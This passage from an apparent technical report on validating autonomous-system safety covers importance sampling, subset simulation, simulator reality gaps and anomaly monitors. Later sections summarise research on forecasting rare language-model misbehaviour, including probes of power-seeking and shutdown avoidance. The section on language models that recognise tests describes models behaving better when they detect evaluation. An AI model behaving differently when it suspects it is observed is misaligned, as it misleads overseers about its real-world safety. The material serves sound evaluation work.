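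The 94.6 per cent figure measures how well the learning program had learned to cause collisions, not how often the planner fails. Before the main trial, Warner and colleagues tried different learning settings on the same planner, and the share of runs with a collision ranged from 3 to 100 per cent. The planner's failure rate would not change with those settings. The 3 per cent from diffusion-based sampling isn't a failure rate either, because that model had also learned to produce dangerous errors.

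Only the ordinary runs give direct evidence of how often collisions occur. If the assumed errors are realistic, 2,000 ordinary runs without a collision give an upper bound, by the rule of three, of about one collision in 670 such manoeuvres.

Measured by log-probability, the stress test's errors were much less likely than the diffusion model's, even though adaptive stress testing is meant to find the *most* likely failure. One probable reason is that the reward included a heavy penalty for ending without a collision. In the preliminary runs, cutting this penalty to a tenth of its default produced much more likely errors but reduced the share of runs with a collision from 96 to 72 per cent. The stress test also added errors that pushed the vehicle's apparent position to the right, although only errors to the left helped cause the collision. Its collisions resembled one another more than the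 diffusion model's did.

The diffusion model caused only nine collisions. Its success rate was far lower than on the lunar lander, but Delecki and colleagues had used 100,000 simulations for that problem. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues blame the planner for the other five.

All of these results depend on sensor errors that Warner and colleagues assumed rather than measured on a real sensor. They assumed that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation along the road of one metre plus 2 per cent of the distance, or two metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. They treat this as an upper limit that a sensor must stay within, so a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

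This is reasonable if real errors differ only in size, but they can also persist. The model draws a new, independent error at every step, so the chance that ten in a row are all more than one standard deviation to the left is about one in 100 million. If a misaligned sensor repeats the same error ten times, the chance is about one in six. Persistent errors can be the dangerous ones, since Delecki and colleagues found that steady offsets made the lunar lander drift off its pad. A sensor could therefore stay within the assumed error size and still cause collisions far more often than the model predicts. A real sensor may also be so much more accurate than the simulated one that most of the simulated collisions would never happen.

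### Importance sampling

Engineers can turn the results of dangerous simulations into a failure rate with importance sampling, the same weighting that testers can use for staged encounters:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ wᵢfᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

N is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. p(xᵢ) is how likely the situation in that run is in real use, and q(xᵢ) is how likely it is in the simulation. If the simulation makes a situation 50 times as common as it really is, each failure in that situation counts as a fiftieth of a failure.

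Suppose something hides the person from the drone's camera in 1 per cent of encounters. The company simulates 500 encounters with a hidden person and 500 with a visible one. The drone misses 20 of the hidden people and none of the visible ones.

| | Hidden | Visible |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real encounters | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Share of simulated encounters | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each miss | 0.02 | 1.98 |
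| Misses | 20 | 0 |
| Weighted misses | 0.4 | 0 |

Dividing 0.4 by 1,000 runs gives a miss rate of 4 in 10,000 encounters. If someone walks under the parcel in one delivery in 1,000 and every miss causes an injury, there will be 4 injuries per 10 million deliveries, which is below the target's limit of 10.

A plain run of 1,000 encounters would contain only about ten hidden people and would produce no misses about two times in three. If it produced one miss, the estimate would be 10 in 10,000, two and a half times too high.

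The weights are accurate only if the 1 per cent figure is. If something actually hides the person in 3 per cent of encounters, the same simulations give 12 injuries per 10 million deliveries, and the drone fails its target. Running more simulations would not reveal this error, because the 1 per cent figure comes from watching gardens.

In this example, the engineers already knew that hidden people were a problem. When engineers don't know where the danger is, the computer can adjust the sampling as it goes. In the cross-entropy method, it runs a batch of simulations, shifts the next batch towards the conditions that came closest to failure, and repeats. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used adaptive importance sampling to estimate the accident probability of OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driving system, in normal traffic.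 Researchers have also used importance sampling to estimate how often aircraft nearly collide. Katz and colleagues note that if the probability is one in a billion, plain simulation would need billions of encounters.

### When a dangerous region is hardly sampled

The drone's estimate has a weak point in the second column of the table, where a single miss among the visible people would have counted as 1.98 misses and raised the estimate from 4 to about 24 in 10,000.

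Suppose that one visible person in 1,000 wears a coat the same colour as the lawn and that the drone never detects her. (Staff at the car company that Song and colleagues worked with have seen a similar problem with pedestrians whose clothes blend into the background.) The coats add about 10 misses per 10,000 encounters, so the true rate is 14 and the drone fails its target. But there is about a 60% chance that none of the 500 visible encounters will include such a coat. The company will then estimate the rate at 4 and have no sign from the results that the estimate is wrong.

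Over many repetitions, the estimates would average 14, which is what statisticians mean when they call importance sampling unbiased. But a company that runs the simulation once could still get an estimate far from 14.

The problem gets worse as the engineers concentrate on the danger they know about. If they simulate 990 hidden people and 10 visible ones, each miss of a visible person has a weight of 99. In about 99 of every 100 such sets of simulations, no coat turns up and the estimate is again too low. In the remaining set, a coat turns up and the estimate jumps to roughly one miss in ten encounters. If they simulate no visible people, they will never discover the problem with the coats, however many simulations they run.

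Automatic methods can make the same mistake. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared samples from the cross-entropy method with the true failures in a simulated driving scenario. The method drew too few failures from two regions and far too many from a third, relatively rare region. An engineer who saw only the samples would have seen many collisions and might have thought the search was going well.

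One remedy is to keep drawing some runs from ordinary conditions, a "defensive mixture" that Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. If half the runs come from ordinary conditions, no weight can be greater than 2, so no single failure can greatly inflate the estimate.

They also derive an upper bound on the failure rate that allows for failures the runs may have missed. For the drone's 1,000 encounters, the bound is about 177 misses in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, more than 40 times the estimate of 4 in 10,000. Almost all of the gap comes from the part of the formula that depends on the largest possible weight. If the company ran 100,000 encounters and the drone missed people in the same proportions, the bound would fall to about 6 in 10,000, which is within the target. That many runs may be feasible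 in a simulator. The company should publish the bound next to the estimate, because 1,000 runs leave the estimate far less certain than it looks.

### Subset simulation

Another way to estimate a small probability is to break it into larger ones. The chance of reaching the top of a long staircase is the chance of reaching the first landing, times the chance of reaching the second from there, and so on. Subset simulation does this with steps towards failure:

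P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(failure | Fₘ₋₁)

In subset simulation, F₁ is a mild kind of trouble, F₂ is a worse kind that can happen only if F₁ does, and so on until the failure itself. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011) explain the method in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*. Two of them had invented it for problems such as whether a building will survive an earthquake.

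For the drone, the engineers could measure the smallest gap between the parcel and the person's head. They simulate 1,000 ordinary encounters and find that the worst tenth had gaps under 90 centimetres, so 90 centimetres becomes the first step. They then need 1,000 encounters with gaps under 90 centimetres, which they can make from the 100 they already have.

The computer takes one of the 100 encounters and makes small random changes to the child's speed, the hedge's position and so on, favouring values that are common in real gardens. Then it simulates the new encounter. If the gap is still under 90 centimetres, the computer adds the new encounter to the set. Otherwise, it adds the old one again. Ten encounters from each of the 100 make a new set of 1,000.

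Suppose the worst tenth of this set had gaps under 50 centimetres, the worst tenth of the next had gaps under 20, and in 40 per cent of the last set the parcel hit the person. The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 in 10,000

This takes about 3,700 simulations, and the last set contains 400 hits for the engineers to study. Running 3,700 ordinary simulations would produce only one or two. The saving grows as failures get rarer. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, this method would take about 5,500 simulations in six steps, whereas ordinary simulation would take a million to produce one failure on average.

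Engineers have some freedom in choosing the steps, because Zuev and colleagues found that keeping anywhere from a tenth to three-tenths of the runs is about equally efficient. The size of the random changes matters more. If the changes are tiny, the 1,000 encounters will be near-copies of one another and add little information. If they are large, most of the new encounters will fall outside the step, and the computer will keep recounting the old ones.

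The method also needs the gaps to shrink gradually as encounters get closer to a hit. This happens with hedge height, because a slightly taller hedge gives the drone slightly less time, so the computer can use the shrinking gaps to find a hit. But the drone might detect a bluish-green coat from far away and a grass-green one not at all. The results for bluish-green coats would then give the computer no reason to try grass-green ones, and if the first 1,000 encounters include no grass-green coat, the later sets may never include one either.

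In their May 2026 review, Song and colleagues asked the carmaker's staff about a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, which applied subset simulation to automated driving using data on how real drivers follow other cars. The staff said they already used similar techniques. Their main concern was the number of factors in a driving scenario, which is large even in simple cases.

Zuev and colleagues, however, designed their version of subset simulation for problems with about a thousand random inputs. Both can be right, because the inputs differ. Those in an earthquake model are mostly small, independent shocks of the same kind. The factors in a street scene include the weather, the road layout and what each pedestrian does, and many of them depend on others. Subset simulation also works by altering scenarios thousands of times, and many of the carmaker's scenarios are recordings of real drives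 that its tools can't freely alter.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Unlike most machines, a software agent can respond to the same request with different actions, because the language model behind it usually picks each word partly at random. An agent asked to tidy a project folder might do it properly 9,999 times and delete a colleague's files once. A company that tries 1,000 different requests once each could easily see no deletions, then release the agent to customers who make a million requests a day.

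In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what will happen at the larger scale. They start with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this by submitting the request repeatedly, or in some cases calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words. One request can therefore count as riskier than another even if it has never produced the behaviour.

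The next step is to predict how bad the worst request will be in a much larger set. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for extreme values such as the highest flood in a century. For such a tail, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ lies close to a straight line:

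ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test requests has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth worst has a probability of 1 in a million. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 13.8, so −ln p falls by a third from the worst 1 in 100 requests to the worst 1 in 1,000. If the line stays straight, every further tenfold increase in requests reduces it by another third. The company could then estimate, without having seen a failure, that the worst of 10,000 requests would go wrong about once in 460 attempts and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

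Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models of the time, mainly with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time.

The other forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale, though most of the probabilities were so small that this made little absolute difference. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

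Requests for dangerous instructions are a form of misuse, so these results may not carry over to accidents. In a second experiment, somewhat closer to accidents, Jones and colleagues gave a model different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. But a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does with access to somebody's files.

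The method assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution. If the company tests its agent on requests from accountants and then sells it to hospitals, the line is fitted to the wrong customers' requests. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the requests change. They suggest building tests from past use or a small trial release, which would help until people find new uses for the agent. They checked forecasts only for sets of requests up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, so a forecast for billions of requests would extend the line well beyond that range.

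Small risks add up over many requests. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a deletion, the chance of at least one deletion is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this total risk, again more accurately than the simpler method.

A newer method applies importance sampling to the model itself. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimate how often the model's response to one fixed request will contain a particular rare event. They copy the model and adjust the copy's internal numbers until the event is common. They then collect responses from the copy and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it.

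They tested this on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could work out independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest group, with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training of the copy. With 128 responses per estimate, plain sampling would almost always have given zero for such events, while 95 per cent of the method's estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

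The copy can undersample a dangerous region, just as the drone's simulator can. If it learns to delete files with one command and almost never uses another that the original model is more likely to use, the estimate will usually be too low, even though the weights of the responses it does produce may look stable. Long responses are also difficult because the weight of a response is the product of one ratio for every word or part of a word. If the original model is 10 per cent more likely than the copy to choose each of 100 words, the weight is almost 14,000.

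Yang and colleagues worked with two small models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so many responses. An agent that works for hours produces far longer sequences than the ones they tested.

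## Checking the simulation against the real world

The estimate of 4 injuries per 10 million deliveries came from a simulator in which the drone missed 4 per cent of the people hidden from its camera. If the real drone misses hidden people more often, the estimate is too low, and running more simulations would not correct it.

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real results the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can mislead engineers. If a simulator is easier than reality, it misses real failures and gives false confidence. If it is harder, it causes false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults that the real machine doesn't have. False confidence is more dangerous because it can lead to a faulty drone flying over somebody's garden.

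### What a simulator can get wrong

The simulator's sensor images may be wrong. A simulated hedge might be a smooth green block, while a real one has gaps, moving leaves and patches of glare. The physics may also be wrong, so that a simulated parcel hangs straight down when a real one would swing. Simulated people may behave differently from real ones. The simulator may also produce some conditions too often or too rarely. For example, something might hide the person in 3 per cent of simulated encounters but only 1 per cent of real ones.

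Timing is easy to overlook. The Department of Defense warns that running a simulation faster than real time can make it less realistic if the system's software is built to run at normal speed. Pausing the simulation while the software works can also distort the result. If the drone's detector needs a second to recognise a child, and the simulator pauses the scene for that second, the test leaves out the three metres a real child would have run.

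For harm to bystanders, people's behaviour probably matters most, because it affects every factor in the injury equation. It determines whether someone walks under the parcel, how much warning the drone gets and whether the person steps aside. It is also the hardest part to model. Engineers can test a winch on a bench and photograph a hedge, but nobody has records of how people respond to a new drone. Replaying older recordings of people in gardens doesn't solve this, because they don't include reactions to the drone, such as a child stopping under the parcel to look up at it.

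Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of driving simulation. Of these, 105 dealt with what the vehicle's sensors perceive, and only 12 with making pedestrians and other vulnerable road users realistic. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. The review covered peer-reviewed papers, so car companies may have done more than it shows.

The drone company could film people during supervised deliveries, then check whether its simulated people move at similar speeds and stay under the parcel for as long as the people filmed. Staged tests can't replace this, because the testers decide how a dummy on a rail moves.

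### Matched tests

Before comparing anything, the company should write down what it wants to use the simulator for, because finding failures, comparing two versions of the software and estimating risk need different evidence. A simulator with too much glare may be good enough for finding failures, since a test crew can check each failure with a dummy, but it would be a poor guide to how often the drone misses people. The company might write that it will use the simulator to estimate the miss rate for people hidden by hedges, sheds or washing, in daylight and dry weather. Results at dusk would then need a separate check.

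Next, testers pick encounters at random from the stated conditions, stage each one in the real world with a dummy, measure where everything was, and rebuild and rerun it in the simulator with the same version of the software. A single pair of runs may still disagree by chance. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem for a robot arm by giving the real and simulated software the same random seed. They also averaged each simulated result over 20 starting positions within a two-centimetre square.

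Testers then need to compare which runs failed, because the averages can be similar even when the simulated and real results disagree completely. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in simulation. They tested an end-to-end system and a modular one, which has separate programs for perception, planning and control. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while a computer adds simulated objects to its sensor data.

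| Runs that failed | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end system, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| All other runs | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Total | 7 of 29 | 5 of 29 | 7 of 29 |

The simulated and real cars failed in different set-ups. The simulated car failed only when the end-to-end system drove the harder course, which the real car always completed with that system. The real car failed in two other set-ups, in which the simulated car never failed. The totals alone could make the simulator look slightly optimistic but roughly right.

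To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real and simulated cars then each completed all eight runs, so the failures had come from perception. The simulated physics was also wrong, with left turns about 45 per cent too tight, but this mattered less. The experiments used few runs with a model car, and the obstacles stood still, so they did not test for errors in simulating people.

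### Correcting the drone's estimate

Suppose the company stages 200 real encounters in which something hides the dummy from the camera, and the drone misses it in 16, or 8 per cent. In the simulator, the drone missed it in 20 of 500 runs, or 4 per cent. If the true rates were the same, a gap at least this large would occur only about three times in 100.

With the real miss rate, the estimate doubles:

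1/1,000 × 0.01 × 0.08 = 8 injuries per 10 million deliveries

As before, someone walks under the parcel in one delivery in 1,000, something hides 1 per cent of those people, and every miss causes an injury. The new estimate is 8 injuries per 10 million deliveries, still below the target's limit of 10. But with only 200 encounters, the 95 per cent interval for the miss rate runs from about 5 to 13 per cent. At 13 per cent there would be 13 injuries per 10 million deliveries, so the company can't yet claim that the drone meets its target. If the drone kept missing 8 per cent, the company would need about 900 encounters in total to bring the upper end of the interval below 10 per cent. The extra 700 would take nearly 120 hours at ten minutes each.

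The company also rebuilds the 200 encounters in the simulator:

| | Simulated drone misses | Simulated drone detects |
|---|---|---|
| Real drone misses | 6 | 10 |
| Real drone detects | 2 | 182 |

The ten encounters in the top right are cases of false confidence, and the two in the bottom left are false alarms. The engineers should look at all twelve. They might find that in seven of the ten, washing on a line kept blowing over the dummy, while the simulated washing hung still. They can then make the simulated washing move, but they need new encounters to check the result, because if they adjust the simulator until it reproduces these 200, its agreement with them is little evidence that it is accurate.

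The factor of two comes from hidden people in daylight and may not apply to the simulator's other numbers. Doubling would not change the miss rate for visible people, because the simulated drone missed none of them. Visible people make up 99 per cent of encounters, so they need matched tests of their own.

### Mixing real and simulated parts

Testers can also combine real and simulated parts in a single test. The US military calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. The Department of Defense defines "live" as actual systems in real places, and "virtual" as simulated systems and surroundings, often with real people operating them. "Constructive" means that models stand in for the systems, which allows very large scenarios without hardware. The department advises starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live parts as the system matures.

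A constructive test of the delivery drone might simulate a whole town and the drones serving it. In a virtual test, a real dispatcher could watch simulated deliveries and decide when to recall a drone. In a mixed test, the real drone could lower a real parcel over an empty field while a computer adds a running child to its camera images. The wind, winch and camera noise would all be real, and nobody could get hurt.

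Adding real parts to a simulation helps only if they replace the parts that were wrong. When Lambertenghi and colleagues put their real car on the track but gave it entirely simulated sensor data, the steering errors disappeared. But the end-to-end system still failed all five runs of the harder course, which the real car had completed every time using its own camera. The modular system failed two of eight runs, compared with four in reality, and its only crash was into a different obstacle. Mixed reality worked better because most of the sensor data came from real sensors.

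Katz and colleagues report that the developers of one version of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, flew 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft and used the data to update and validate their simulations. The aircraft had to stay well apart for safety, so the developers relied on simulation to test the near collisions that the system is meant to prevent. The system then flew for nine months in ordinary operations across the United States, which showed that its alerts and tracking needed further changes.

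### Getting more from a few real tests

If real and simulated results tend to agree, a large number of simulations can make a small number of real tests more precise. The estimate becomes

estimate = R + β × (S_all − S_matched)

R is the real miss rate in the matched encounters, S_matched is the simulated miss rate in the same encounters, and S_all is the simulated miss rate in a much larger set. If the matched encounters were unusually hard, S_matched will be higher than S_all, and the formula lowers the estimate. The weight β determines how much the simulated results change the estimate.

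Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, calculate how much this helps. With n matched tests, k extra simulations and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated results, the best choice of β multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − ρ² × k/(n + k)

For a car's average distance from the nearest other vehicle at intersections, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and 138 matched drives plus 781 simulated ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulator was almost no help.

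Badithela and colleagues used a related method with 60 matched trials of a robot arm. When the correlation between simulated and real results was about 0.6 to 0.7, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent. In a third experiment, the correlation was close to zero and the method did not reduce the number needed.

In the drone's 200 matched encounters, the correlation between real and simulated misses is about 0.5. Even with unlimited simulations, the variance would fall by only a quarter, so the 200 real encounters would give about as much precision as 270 without simulation. The upper end of the interval would fall from about 13 to 12 per cent, which is still too high.

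These methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues note that they don't replace separate tests of rare extremes. If the drone missed nobody in the matched encounters, there would be no misses to compare, and running a thousand more simulations couldn't make up for that.

### Choosing which real tests to run

A simulator can also help testers choose real-world tests that the system is likely to fail. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method for pairs of systems in which the target, the system testers care about, is expensive to test and the other is cheap.

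The method starts with a few random tests of the target and trains a small model to predict how badly the target will do in other scenarios. It then shortlists scenarios unlike those it has already tried. It combines the model's prediction for each one with easily obtained results from similar scenarios, using the same kind of correction as the formula above. It picks a varied batch from the shortlisted scenarios with a high predicted risk, tests the target on them and retrains the model.

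Parashar and colleagues tried this method on four tasks, and it found up to twice as many failures as other methods. The target was a simulation in two of the tasks and a set of real road images in the third. Only the fourth used a real machine, a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. For that task, they had 2,000 simulated runs and made 30 real ones, ten at random and 20 that the method chose. About 60 per cent of the method's tests were failures, compared with 50 per cent for an earlier method. The most severe failures made up 20 per cent of its tests, while the earlier method found none.

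The robot results come from only two repetitions. The real robot also used different control software from the simulated one. Some of its failures depended on the test area, such as stopping near the cardboard boxes that surrounded it.

It is also unclear how much the proxy system contributed. When Parashar and colleagues left out its results on a driving task with 170 tests of the target, the share of tests that failed rose slightly, from 32 to 35 per cent, although the failures were a little less varied. The correlation between the proxy and the target was only about 0.15 in that task's dangerous scenarios. On the road images, where the correlation was about 0.5, including the proxy results raised the share from 17 to 24 per cent. The drone company could use such a method to find where its simulator is too optimistic. As with other searches for failures, the share of tests that fail isn't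 a miss rate.

### Simulators that generate video

Older driving simulators resemble video games, with roads and cars that artists have built. Others reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions so that the car can take a slightly different path through it. In the newest kind, a generative world model creates the camera images. As *ZYT-World* (2026) describes the process, the model uses the previous images and the car's planned movement to generate what the cameras would see next. The driving software responds to those images, and the cycle repeats.

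Generative simulators can produce images that look very real, and nobody has to build each street by hand. But every image depends on earlier generated ones, so errors can accumulate. *RAD-2* (2026) lists this drift as a weakness of these simulators, along with the computing power they need.

Developers have started to compare such simulators with reality. In November, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reported that six versions of the company's driving software ranked in the same order in the simulator as in tests with real vehicles. The correlations were −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late. They are presumably negative because one measure counts good results and the other bad ones. But with only six versions, the first correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to −0.99.

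Even a perfect ranking doesn't give a failure rate. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) compared four stages of a robot's training on opening and closing drawers:

| Success rate | First stage | Second | Third | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated video | 13.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| Real robot | 0% | 63.0% | 79.7% | 87.1% |

The simulator ranked the versions in the right order, but it underestimated how often the worst version failed and overestimated how often the best one did. Its failure rate for the final version was more than twice the real one. The real figures came from separate trials, so they can't show whether the same attempts failed in both settings. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used the same starting positions in simulation and in reality, 20 for each of four tasks. It found strong correlations between the two sets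 of scores, with slightly higher scores in the simulator.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) switched from a reconstruction-based simulator to a generative one for producing the images, and kept the driving software, traffic and physics the same. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the images. But two simulators that agree may share the same mistakes, so comparing them can't replace comparing a simulator with real driving.

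On this evidence, a generative simulator can help a company decide which of two software versions to develop further, at least if one is clearly better. Its results are much weaker evidence of how often a vehicle will injure someone. A survey of the field, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), warns that driving software that copes with unfamiliar images can still fail when other people's behaviour changes. It recommends that developers publish how often their systems fail when interacting with their surroundings, especially in new cities and rare encounters.

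### Language models that recognise a test

Testers usually try out a software agent in a copy of a computer system with invented files and colleagues. The language model behind the agent may recognise the test, meaning that its behaviour depends on signs that the situation is artificial, such as placeholder names or a folder with no history. (As with "notice", the word doesn't imply awareness.)

Developers and outside evaluators have seen many recent models recognise tests. Some write in their reasoning that they appear to be in a test, and some behave better when they do. In some experiments, unwanted behaviour became more common when researchers weakened the internal signals linked to recognising a test. Counting the written remarks gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

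Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in one in 1,000 of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the testers will see one deletion per 10,000 tasks and think the agent is ten times safer than it is. For the same reason, 3,000 tests without a deletion would count as only about 300, so the rule of three would give an upper bound of one deletion per 100 tasks, not one per 1,000. If the agent recognises every test, the results put no limit on how often it will delete the wrong file in real use.

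A simulation can also overstate harm, since an agent may take less care with files that are obviously fake. Matched tests can help detect this error too. Testers can rerun past tasks from real users in a sealed copy of the system and compare the results with those from invented tasks. They can also remove signs of a test one at a time, for example by giving the folder a realistic history, and see whether deletions become more common. If so, they should give little weight to clean results from the more artificial version.

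## Testing whether the system itself notices a sensitive situation

So far, M has been a single figure for the chance that the drone keeps lowering its parcel with somebody underneath. M depends on five steps in the drone's software, which must in turn perceive the person, recognise when a scene is too strange for its usual judgements, predict what lowering the parcel will do, compare the expected harm with a threshold, and choose a fallback. Testers who know which step failed can tell the engineers what to fix.

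If M is to be 4 in 10,000 and every failed step leads to a miss, each of the five steps can fail only about once in 12,500 encounters. But one step can sometimes make up for another's failure. A drone that can't make out a person in fog may still stop because the picture is unlike anything in its training data.

### How sure the detector is

A typical detector gives each part of the camera picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain a person. To weigh risks with these scores, engineers need them to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 2 per cent of the cases with a score of 0.02 contain a person. Neural networks are often overconfident. Testers can check the calibration by collecting, say, 5,000 cases with a score of 0.02 and counting how many contain a person. If they find 300 instead of 100, the real chance is about 6 per cent, and the engineers can correct the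 scores to match.

Conformal prediction turns such scores into a rule with a guarantee. Suppose testers stage 2,499 encounters with a dummy under the parcel and record the detector's score in each. They set the alarm threshold at the lowest of these scores, so the drone would have stopped every time. If the next real encounter is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to take any of the 2,500 places in the ranking. The chance that it comes last, and so falls below the threshold, is 1 in 2,500, or 4 in 10,000. With n encounters and the threshold at the k-th lowest score,

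chance of a miss ≤ k/(n + 1)

This works for any detector. But the 4 in 10,000 is an average over all the sets of encounters the testers might have staged. For the set they did stage, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 12 in 10,000, which is above the company's target.

The guarantee is also an average over people. If something hides one person in 100, the drone could miss 4 per cent of the hidden people and still meet the guarantee, so the company should calibrate separately for hidden people. The guarantee no longer holds if the drone moves to shared courtyards, where people approach differently. It also doesn't limit false alarms. If one dummy was almost invisible, its score may have been so low that the drone would now stop for half of all empty lawns.

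### Scenes unlike the training data

A detector's scores are unreliable for scenes that differ greatly from its training pictures. Recognising such scenes is called out-of-distribution detection. In one common method, engineers treat the list of numbers that the neural network computes for each training picture as a position in space. When the drone photographs a new garden, it computes a position for that picture in the same way and measures the distance to the nearest training pictures. If the distance is greater than it is for 99 per cent of ordinary gardens, the drone treats the scene as unfamiliar. Other methods compare the outputs of several separately trained networks and treat disagreement as a warning.

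To test this, engineers can remove every picture of snow from the training data, retrain the network, and see how often it flags snowy gardens. They can repeat this with trampolines, paddling pools and dusk. The results show how well the method flags the kinds of scene somebody thought to remove, which may be easier to flag than those nobody thought of.

Researchers often report a score called AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms for most delivery companies. For example, if the strangeness scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 has to flag about a quarter of familiar pictures to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

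Some dangerous scenes don't look strange. A person in a coat the colour of the lawn may look just like a lawn to the network, so the distance is small and the drone carries on. A new kind of garden gnome may look very strange but be harmless.

### Ordinary objects with an unusual meaning

Suppose a large cardboard box is on the lawn, with a pair of small shoes beside it. The drone recognises the box and the shoes, and neither is a person, but most adults would suspect that a child is in the box. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* is one of several recent papers about such scenes, called semantic anomalies, in which each object is recognisable but the arrangement is unusual and possibly dangerous.

 

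Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, are the main tool for finding these anomalies because their training data includes a great deal about boxes, shoes and children. But *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) warns that asking such a model directly whether a scene is odd gives unreliable answers, and proposes a structured series of questions instead. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses two stages. Software turns the picture into a written description, then a language model labels the description "Normal" or "Anomaly" and adds a confidence score. The language model receives only the description, so if the shoes are left out, it cannot use them to infer that a child may be present.

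Speed is another difficulty. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a vision-language model that checks the scene once or twice a second and hands control to a fail-safe system if it detects a problem with high confidence. A child running at three metres a second covers 1.5 to 3 metres between checks, so such a monitor could help with the stationary box but not with a child running out from behind a hedge.

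How odd a scene looks doesn't always show whether a car should stop. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, therefore judged what the car did rather than how strange the scene looked. A vision-language model takes video that ends before the outcome and predicts what the car should do. The monitor then compares that prediction with what the car did.

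They tested it on 235 generated clips and compared it with a model that judged the whole video in one step. The published rates work out as follows:

| | Wrong behaviour caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 59 of 110 | 9 of 125 |
| Two steps | 85 of 110 | 15 of 125 |

The two-step monitor caught many more failures but raised six more false alarms. It still missed almost a quarter of the failures, and it can assess the car's movement only once the car has moved, which may be too late to prevent harm. The drone company might get more use from running such a monitor on its recordings, where it could pick out near misses that the drone logged as normal deliveries.

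### Predicting what the action will do

Predicting whether a falling parcel will hit a running child is mostly geometry. The drone estimates where the child will be in one second and whether the parcel will be there too. Engineers can also use conformal prediction here to set a safety margin, by comparing predicted and actual positions in recordings of people in gardens. If, for example, 95 per cent of people were within 1.2 metres of the predicted spot, the drone can keep the parcel out of a circle of that radius around the child's predicted position.

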